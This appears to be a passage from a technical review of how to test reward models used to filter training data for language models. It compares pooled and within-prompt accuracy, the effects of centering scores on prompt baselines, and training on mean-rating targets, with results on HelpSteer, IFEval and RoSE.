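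Refusals show how much the definition of a good response matters. Users often complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request, so Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels in the training data. The smaller version of WildReward preferred a correct refusal on 90.4 percent of the relevant RM-Bench prompts when trained with the corrections, but on only 28.5 percent when trained without them. A pooled test based on uncorrected complaints would favor scorers that rate correct refusals too low.

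WildReward's advantage did not appear in a test with independent labels. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used it to select the top 30 percent of HelpSteer responses, those responses had a mean human rating of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for their six main reward models. HelpSteer's prompts and raters differ from WildChat's, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it gives developers little reason to expect WildReward to filter other data better.

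### Matching the test to the use

For best-of-N, the appropriate test is accuracy within prompts, or recovery if the developer wants to know how much quality the selection adds. The test responses should come from the same model that will generate the best-of-N candidates. A correlation pooled across prompts is a poor substitute because it can be high even when the selection within each prompt is nearly random.

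Landesberg considers pooled agreement often appropriate for comparing language models. But most of the pooled agreement in the main test came from prompt means, which don't affect a comparison of models on the same prompts. A better check is whether the average paired difference between two models' scores matches human judgments. With many models, a developer can compare whole rankings, as Frick and colleagues did. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, LMArena's post about their benchmark, suggests that accuracy may be better for tasks that rank responses, and that Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, may be better for tasks that rank models.

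A scorer can rank models well even if it is often wrong about single responses. Suppose model A's response is better on every prompt, but a judge picks it only 55 percent of the time. Over 1,000 prompts, A will win about 550 comparisons, with a standard error of about 16, so the judge will almost certainly rank A first. But averaging doesn't correct a consistent bias. If the judge picks B more often because B writes longer answers, adding prompts will make the wrong result look more certain.

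For filtering, the test has to compare responses across prompts. Pooled ROC-AUC does this, but it gives equal weight to every comparison between a good and a bad response, including those far from the cutoff. Suppose two scorers rank the same five good (G) and five bad (B) responses from best to worst:

- scorer 1: B G G G G G B B B B
- scorer 2: G G G G B B B B B G

Both scorers have a ROC-AUC of 0.80, since each gets 20 of the 25 comparisons right. But if the developer keeps only the top two responses, scorer 1 selects one good and one bad, and scorer 2 selects two good ones. A more direct test is to select the fraction of data that the developer plans to keep and measure its average quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski propose this as a standard test, after a controlled comparison in which the reward model with the best within-prompt accuracy did not select the best data.

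A pooled test needs labels that are comparable across prompts. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings may not be, because they hardly differ between prompts. A pooled test on them could penalize a reward model for giving low scores when all of a prompt's responses are poor. Automatic checks such as IFEval's avoid this problem for the instructions they cover. For other prompts, a developer can have people rate a random sample of responses one at a time, in shuffled order, using written criteria that apply to every topic.

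## Removing the prompt's contribution, and what that costs

A developer who wants to compare responses across prompts can first try to remove the prompt's contribution to each score. This is usually done by centering, which subtracts an estimate of the prompt's average score from each score. Centering removes the prompt's contribution, but it also removes real differences in response quality between prompts. In the most direct test so far, centering made the selected responses worse.

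### Subtracting a baseline

To estimate a prompt's average, a developer can have a language model write m reference responses to it, separate from the candidates for selection. The same reward model scores them, and the developer subtracts their mean:

centered score(x, y) = r(x, y) − (1/m) Σⱼ r(x, refⱼ).

Adding c(x) to every score for the prompt raises both terms by c(x), so the centered score stays the same. Using a single baseline response (m = 1) takes less compute. A developer can also replace each score with its rank within the prompt, such as the share of the prompt's other responses that score lower.

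Suppose three reference answers to the career question score 2.0, 2.6 and 2.9, and three reference stories about the bear score −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1. The single baseline in the table is the lowest-scoring reference for each prompt.

| Score | Career answer 1 | Career answer 2 | Bear story 1 | Bear story 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| Minus the mean of three references | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
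| Minus one baseline response | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Rank within the prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two highest original scores are both for career answers. After any of the corrections, the top two are one career answer and one bear story, and adding 5 to every score for the bear prompt wouldn't change that.

A single baseline depends heavily on which response the developer draws. With the career reference that scored 2.9, both career answers would come out 0.9 lower. If responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of s, the mean of m references typically differs from the true average by s/√m, which is s with one reference and 0.29s with twelve. All the candidates for a prompt share this error, so it acts like a new, random offset.

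### What else the subtraction removes

If a score is quality plus a prompt offset, the offset cancels and leaves

centered score(x, y) = quality(x, y) − average quality of the references for x.

A centered score measures how much better a response is than the reference responses to the same prompt, rather than how good it is overall. Suppose an answer to a hard logic puzzle has a quality of 1 and its references average 0, while an answer to an easy question has a quality of 4 and its references also average 4. The centered scores are 1 and 0, so pooled selection would rank the puzzle answer higher even though it is the worse answer.

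Ranks also discard the size of the gaps between responses' scores. If every prompt has four responses, each prompt gets the same four ranks, so keeping the top quarter of the pool by rank is the same as keeping the best response to each prompt.

In reinforcement learning, losing the differences between prompts does little harm. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled responses to each prompt from the starting model before training, then subtracted their mean score from each reward for that prompt. In human-assisted evaluations on four test sets, the resulting model's responses won against those from ordinary PPO training more often than they lost, by 6 to 28 percentage points. Subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change which model is optimal in theory, so the gain probably comes from steadier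 training, and it isn't evidence that centering helps to filter data.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, used a single baseline for filtering. They gave Llama 3 chat models only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that the models wrote the user's question themselves and then answered it. This produced 4 million instructions with responses. One of the measures they offer for filtering the data is

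reward difference = r(x, chat model's response) − r(x, base model's response),

where the base model is Llama 3 before its training as an assistant, prompted with a few examples. Zero has a meaning here, because a positive difference says that the reward model prefers the chat model's response. Xu and colleagues suggest that such responses could benefit fine-tuning. The measure makes sense for a developer who wants to know what the base model could learn. But an excellent answer to an easy question can have a difference near zero, since the base model may answer it well too.

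Developers sometimes correct for the source of the data instead of the prompt. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes selecting preference pairs from Magpie data written by several language models. ArmoRM's scores did not follow the order the Skywork developers expected from the models' strength, and they suspected that ArmoRM was biased. They adjusted the scores so that the peaks of the models' score distributions matched the expected order. This adjustment adds an outside belief, that stronger models write better responses. It does not remove differences between prompts from the same source, including their offsets.

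### Learning the offset

A reward model can also learn to predict a prompt's average score, which avoids generating references. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added a second output to the reward model, C, which the network computes at the end of the prompt, before it reads the response. During training, they added this term to the Bradley-Terry loss, with a small weight:

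(r₊ − C)² + (r₋ − C)²,

where r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. C then approximates the prompt's mean score, and reinforcement learning uses r − C as the reward.

They were also concerned about a bias that could change rankings within a prompt, which a constant offset for each prompt can't do. If every request for an advertisement in the training data is answered with an advertisement, and every request for a technical article with an article, the reward model can learn a score level for each format. If the level for articles is higher, a language model might later get a higher score by answering a request for an advertisement with a technical article.

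Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompt-response pairs in 20 formats to study this. An ordinary reward model gave technical articles very high scores, and their method brought the formats' averages closer together. One prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. The ordinary model ranked a technical article first, at −3.01, just above an advertisement at −3.15. With their method, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76.

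Subtracting C cannot have caused this reversal, because C is the same for every response to a prompt. The change must come from training the network differently. With r̄ for the average of the two scores, the added term equals

2(r̄ − C)² + (r₊ − r₋)² / 2.

The first part makes C match the prompt's mean. The second penalizes any gap between the two responses' scores, although the Bradley-Terry loss depends on a gap to distinguish them.

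That may help explain why the method can make a reward model less accurate. On a standard benchmark, accuracy fell from 89.7 to 74.0 percent on ordinary chat and from 41.9 to 34.4 percent on difficult chat, but rose by about 3 points on both safety and reasoning. The language models trained with the corrected rewards did better on DROP (31.6 against 29.5) but slightly worse on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (2.98 against 3.09). A version that also corrected for length reached 3.67 on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues did not test using the corrected scores to select data.

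### Centering on rated responses

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's Poolwise protocol takes a pool of responses with scores from a reward model and quality labels from another source. It keeps a fixed fraction of the pool, chosen by score (30 percent in the main tests), and reports the average label of those responses. It reports accuracy within prompts separately, so that good ranking within prompts can't offset poor selection across the pool.

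The experiments used the HelpSteer responses with human helpfulness ratings, the IFEval responses with automatic checks, and the RoSE dataset. RoSE has 500 news articles and eight summaries of each, labeled by how much of the important content a summary includes.

For centering, two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, generated twelve reference responses to each HelpSteer and RoSE prompt and six to each IFEval prompt. The table shows what happened to the top 30 percent of HelpSteer responses (454).

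| Reward model | Mean rating, original scores | Mean rating, centered scores | Share of selection replaced | Mean rating of responses removed | Mean rating of responses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.27 | 2.94 | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 3.24 | 2.98 | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 3.20 | 3.06 | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 |
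| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.33 | 3.20 | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.28 | 3.13 | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.31 | 3.25 | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 |

Centering lowered the mean rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and every confidence interval excluded zero. Random selection gives a mean rating of 2.83, so centering removed between about a seventh and three quarters of the improvement over random selection, depending on the model. Ratings fell at every fraction from 10 to 70 percent, and for five of the six models the drop was largest at 10 percent.

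The first three models in the table learned from preference pairs, which don't determine each prompt's offset. They still lost 0.15 to 0.33 points when the offset was removed, whereas removing an arbitrary offset should have improved the selection. The three models that learned from ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15 points. ArmoRM and DPA-Mistral, which have documented exposure to HelpSteer's ratings, lost the least, so memorized ratings don't explain the result.

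The same thing happened with other kinds of scorers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, used as LLM judges, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points. WildReward, the model trained on user satisfaction, lost 0.17.

### Which prompts the selection comes from

Centering keeps the order of responses within each prompt, so it can only change how many responses are selected from each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measure this effect separately from ranking errors by calculating the best selection possible without reordering the responses within any prompt.

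Suppose a scorer ranks two responses to each of two prompts. For prompt A, the response ranked first has a rating of 2 and the second has a rating of 4. For prompt B, the first has a rating of 3 and the second has a rating of 1. A developer who keeps the top response to each prompt gets an average rating of 2.5. Keeping both responses to A instead would give 3.0, the highest average possible for two responses while following the scorer's rankings within each prompt. Ignoring the rankings and keeping the responses rated 4 and 3 would give 3.5. The gap between 2.5 and 3.0 is the allocation headroom, and the gap between 3.0 and 3.5 is the ordering headroom.

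On HelpSteer, the six models' original scores had an allocation headroom of 0.36 to 0.48 points and an ordering headroom of 0.04 to 0.06. Centering raised the allocation headroom to between 0.45 and 0.76 and left the ordering headroom unchanged. With prompts split into thirds by their candidates' average rating, the top third supplied 29 to 102 fewer selected responses after centering, and the bottom third supplied 28 to 91 more.

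Ranking within prompts can still matter even though the ordering headroom is small, because the ideal selection doesn't have to take a response from every prompt and can avoid those where the scorer ranks badly. The allocation headroom probably overestimates what a better scorer could gain, since the ideal selection uses the human ratings, including their random errors.

HelpSteer also allows a comparison with selection by rank within each prompt. On one half of the prompts, the responses that ArmoRM scored highest for each prompt had a mean rating of 3.24. The top 30 percent of responses overall had a mean rating of 3.40, even though this selection kept slightly more responses.

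### Milder corrections

Noise in the baseline accounts for some of the loss, but apparently not most of it. With one reference response instead of twelve, the six models lost 0.08 to 0.33 points. When each response was centered on the other rated responses to its prompt, the models lost 0.19 to 0.30 points with one of those responses and 0.14 to 0.21 with all three. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski extrapolate that the loss would still be 0.10 to 0.17 points with an unlimited number of responses.

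They also tried subtracting only a fraction of the reference mean. They chose the fraction that worked best on half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. The best fraction was zero, which leaves the scores unchanged, in eleven of the twelve cases and 0.1 in the other.

A more flexible correction predicts a response's rating as

predicted rating = a + b₁ · (score − reference mean) + b₂ · reference mean.

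Equal values of b₁ and b₂ reproduce the original order, and b₂ = 0 gives full centering. When this formula was fitted on half of the prompts and tested on the other half, the mean rating of the selected responses changed by between −0.01 and +0.02 points. Using the reference mean therefore gave no clear improvement over the original scores.

Prompt-level information was useful on its own. A predictor that used only this information, and so couldn't distinguish between responses to the same prompt, selected responses with a mean rating of 3.02 to 3.15. For both Skywork models, it did better than centered scores.

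### Summaries, checkable instructions and other references

The RoSE results were weaker. Centering lowered the share of important content in the selected summaries for five of the six models, by 0.7 to 5.2 percentage points, and four of these losses were statistically distinguishable from zero. For ArmoRM, the share rose by 0.3 points (interval −0.7 to 1.5), which is too small a gain to show that centering helped but does show that it doesn't always do noticeable harm.

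On IFEval, centering lowered the share of selected responses that followed their instructions by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points, and every interval for the change was below zero. HelpSteer's raters may have graded some topics more generously than others, which would make a reward model with the same bias look better with its original scores than it should. IFEval's program applies fixed rules, so rater leniency can't explain the loss there. IFEval's prompts also differ greatly in difficulty, and centering removes those differences from the scores.

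The choice of references changed the size of the loss. With six references from Phi-3.5-mini, the losses on HelpSteer ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 points, and the smallest, for DPA-Mistral, was not distinguishable from zero. With six references from Qwen, the losses ranged from 0.11 to 0.36. The original references were also two to three times as long as HelpSteer's responses. If a reward model has a length bias, that bias may affect the reference mean and the candidates' scores differently, so subtracting the mean can introduce a new error.

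Human helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 hardly differ between prompts, which would seem to favor centering. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centered each score there on the score of the other response to the same prompt, the share of selected responses that people had rated below the alternative fell from 21–27 percent to 10–18 percent. But the mean human rating of the selected responses also fell, by 0.01 to 0.24 points. This is a harsh test because a baseline of one response is very noisy. Still, it suggests that similar human ratings across prompts aren't enough to make centering worthwhile.

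### Training on each prompt's mean rating

If a prompt's score level contains useful information, a reward model should select better when training teaches it the right level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by varying the second part of the loss for training on ratings:

loss = error in differences within the prompt + (mean score − target)².

They trained models in three ways. The correct version used the prompt's own mean rating as the target. The permuted version used the mean rating of another, randomly assigned prompt. The omitted version left out the second term, so training determined only differences within prompts. The permuted version is a control because it has the same kind of loss as the correct version but the wrong target.

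The models started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. Each version had five training runs with matched starting values and data order. The table shows the average results on 1,123 other prompts. Pair accuracy is the share of response pairs within a prompt that the model ranks in the same order as the human ratings.

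| Model size | Target | Pair accuracy | Mean rating of top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion | permuted | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion | omitted | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion | permuted | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion | omitted | 74.2% | 3.202 |

At the larger size, correct targets improved the mean rating by 0.118 points over omitted targets and 0.111 over permuted ones. At the smaller size, the gains were 0.095 and 0.122. All four gains were positive in each of the five matched runs. Yet the models without a mean target had the highest pair accuracy at both sizes, so a developer who chose by pair accuracy would have picked a model that selects worse data.

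The models without a mean target still did far better than random selection, which gives 2.85 on these prompts. Some of that improvement comes from their ranking within prompts. The rest would have to come from score levels the network learned without direct training on them.

Correct targets also helped when the models learned from 6,667 HelpSteer2 preference pairs with ratings. For the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the 30 percent of responses scored highest in the separate HelpSteer test set had a mean rating of 3.22 with correct targets, 3.16 with omitted targets, 3.14 with permuted targets and 3.04 with Bradley-Terry training. HelpSteer2's ratings hardly differ between prompts by the usual measure, but a pair's mean rating still gives the model information about how good those two responses are. The Bradley-Terry comparison is less controlled than the others because that version used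 different training settings.

Centering lowered the correct-target model's mean rating from 3.22 to 3.08. In a repeat of the experiment, centering also reduced the advantage of correct targets over permuted ones from 0.10 to 0.03 points, as we would expect if most of that advantage came from the score levels.

### From better ratings to better models

Higher-rated training data doesn't necessarily produce a better language model. In a preliminary comparison, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered one training pool twice, once with the original scores and once with centered ones. Of the responses selected either time, only 30 percent were selected both times. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection with DPO. LLM judges showed no clear preference between the two models, with win rates of about 51 percent and intervals that included 50.

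This is weak evidence that the choice of filter doesn't matter. Both trained models also won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the untrained starting model, so the training had little measurable effect with either selection. In one version of the experiment, the judges often changed their choice when the two responses swapped places. A larger training run could still show a difference.

The case against centering therefore rests on the ratings and checks of the selected responses. The human ratings cover only 378 prompts, and they differ between prompts. If all prompts in a collection got equally good answers, centering would remove less information about response quality. The six main reward models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the ones trained for the experiment on targets are much smaller.

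Centering might also help compare language models that answered different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski randomly assigned five language models to four groups of prompts, twenty times. The ranking by mean reward differed from the ranking on all prompts in zero to twelve of the twenty assignments, depending on the reward model. Centering changed the agreement with an LLM judge's ranking by at most 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Having every model answer the same prompts is more reliable.

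### Average rating against balanced topics

Poolwise measures the average quality of a selection, but a developer may also need the selection to cover many topics, and these goals can conflict. Yu and colleagues abandoned a single cutoff in CoT-Self-Instruct because it changed the mix of topics. A filter could have caused the same change while raising the average rating.

In the earlier example, two equally large topics have mean scores of 1.0 and −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single cutoff of 1 keeps 28 percent of the data, 88 percent of it from the first topic. Separate cutoffs that keep 28 percent of each topic preserve the equal mix. If the difference between the topics is entirely real quality, the separate cutoffs lower the average quality of the selection by 0.31 points. If the difference is entirely an offset in the scores, they raise it by 0.26. The two methods give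 the same average quality when a little under half of the difference is real.

A developer might accept the loss of 0.31 points because the average rating doesn't measure whether the training data covers the topics the model needs to learn. If the first topic is trivia and the second is medical advice, a language model trained almost entirely on trivia answers could be worse for its users, even though its training data has a higher average rating.

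Centering each prompt's scores is a poor way to get this balance. It favors prompts whose responses vary widely, so it doesn't guarantee any particular mix, and it discards differences in quality between prompts on the same topic. A developer can instead decide how much of each topic to keep and select by original score within the topic. The filter can then drop every response to a hard or incoherent prompt without removing the topic. This still leaves offsets between prompts on the same topic, but the HelpSteer and IFEval results suggest that removing them would often do more harm than good.

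### Comparing responses to different prompts

Instead of removing the score level, a developer can collect the information that determines it. One way is to have annotators compare responses to different prompts, as Sun and colleagues propose. The Bradley-Terry probability for such a pair is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) ).

The prediction depends on the difference between the two scores, which an offset now changes by c(x₁) − c(x₂). With the original scores, the reward model predicts an 88 percent chance that a person prefers the second career answer, at 2.4, to the first bear story, at 0.4. If all the bear scores rise by 5, the prediction falls to 5 percent. Annotators' choices between such pairs could distinguish the original reward model from the shifted one, which comparisons within each prompt could not do, however many were collected.

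Annotators may also label pairs of responses more accurately when the responses come from different prompts. In one example from Sun and colleagues, annotators correctly label 67.5 percent of pairs from the same prompt. Under the same assumptions, they correctly label 72.5 percent of pairs from different prompts if average response quality varies as much across prompts as response quality varies within one prompt.

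Sun and colleagues tested the idea with six language models and two conversation datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Each reward model learned from 40,000 comparisons and then chose the best of 500 responses to a prompt. Reward models trained on pairs of responses to different prompts generally chose better responses than those trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt.

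Pairing responses from different prompts helped more when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. When the researchers built each same-prompt pair from the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, training on those pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and pairs from different prompts helped a great deal. When they used the best and worst of the ten instead, the advantage of pairs from different prompts mostly disappeared. Randomly chosen pairs had quality differences close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary preference data may often have this problem.

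Existing reward models, not people, labeled these comparisons, with simulated errors that depended only on the difference between two scores. People may make more errors when comparing responses to different prompts than responses to the same prompt, even when the difference in quality is the same. And if the labeling model had learned only from pairs that shared a prompt, its own prompt offsets would affect its labels for comparisons across prompts, and the new model would learn those offsets.

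The test also only measured choosing among responses to a single prompt, where the offset cancels. A Poolwise-style test could measure whether comparisons between prompts improve data filtering, with people making the comparisons and separate ratings used to judge the selected responses.
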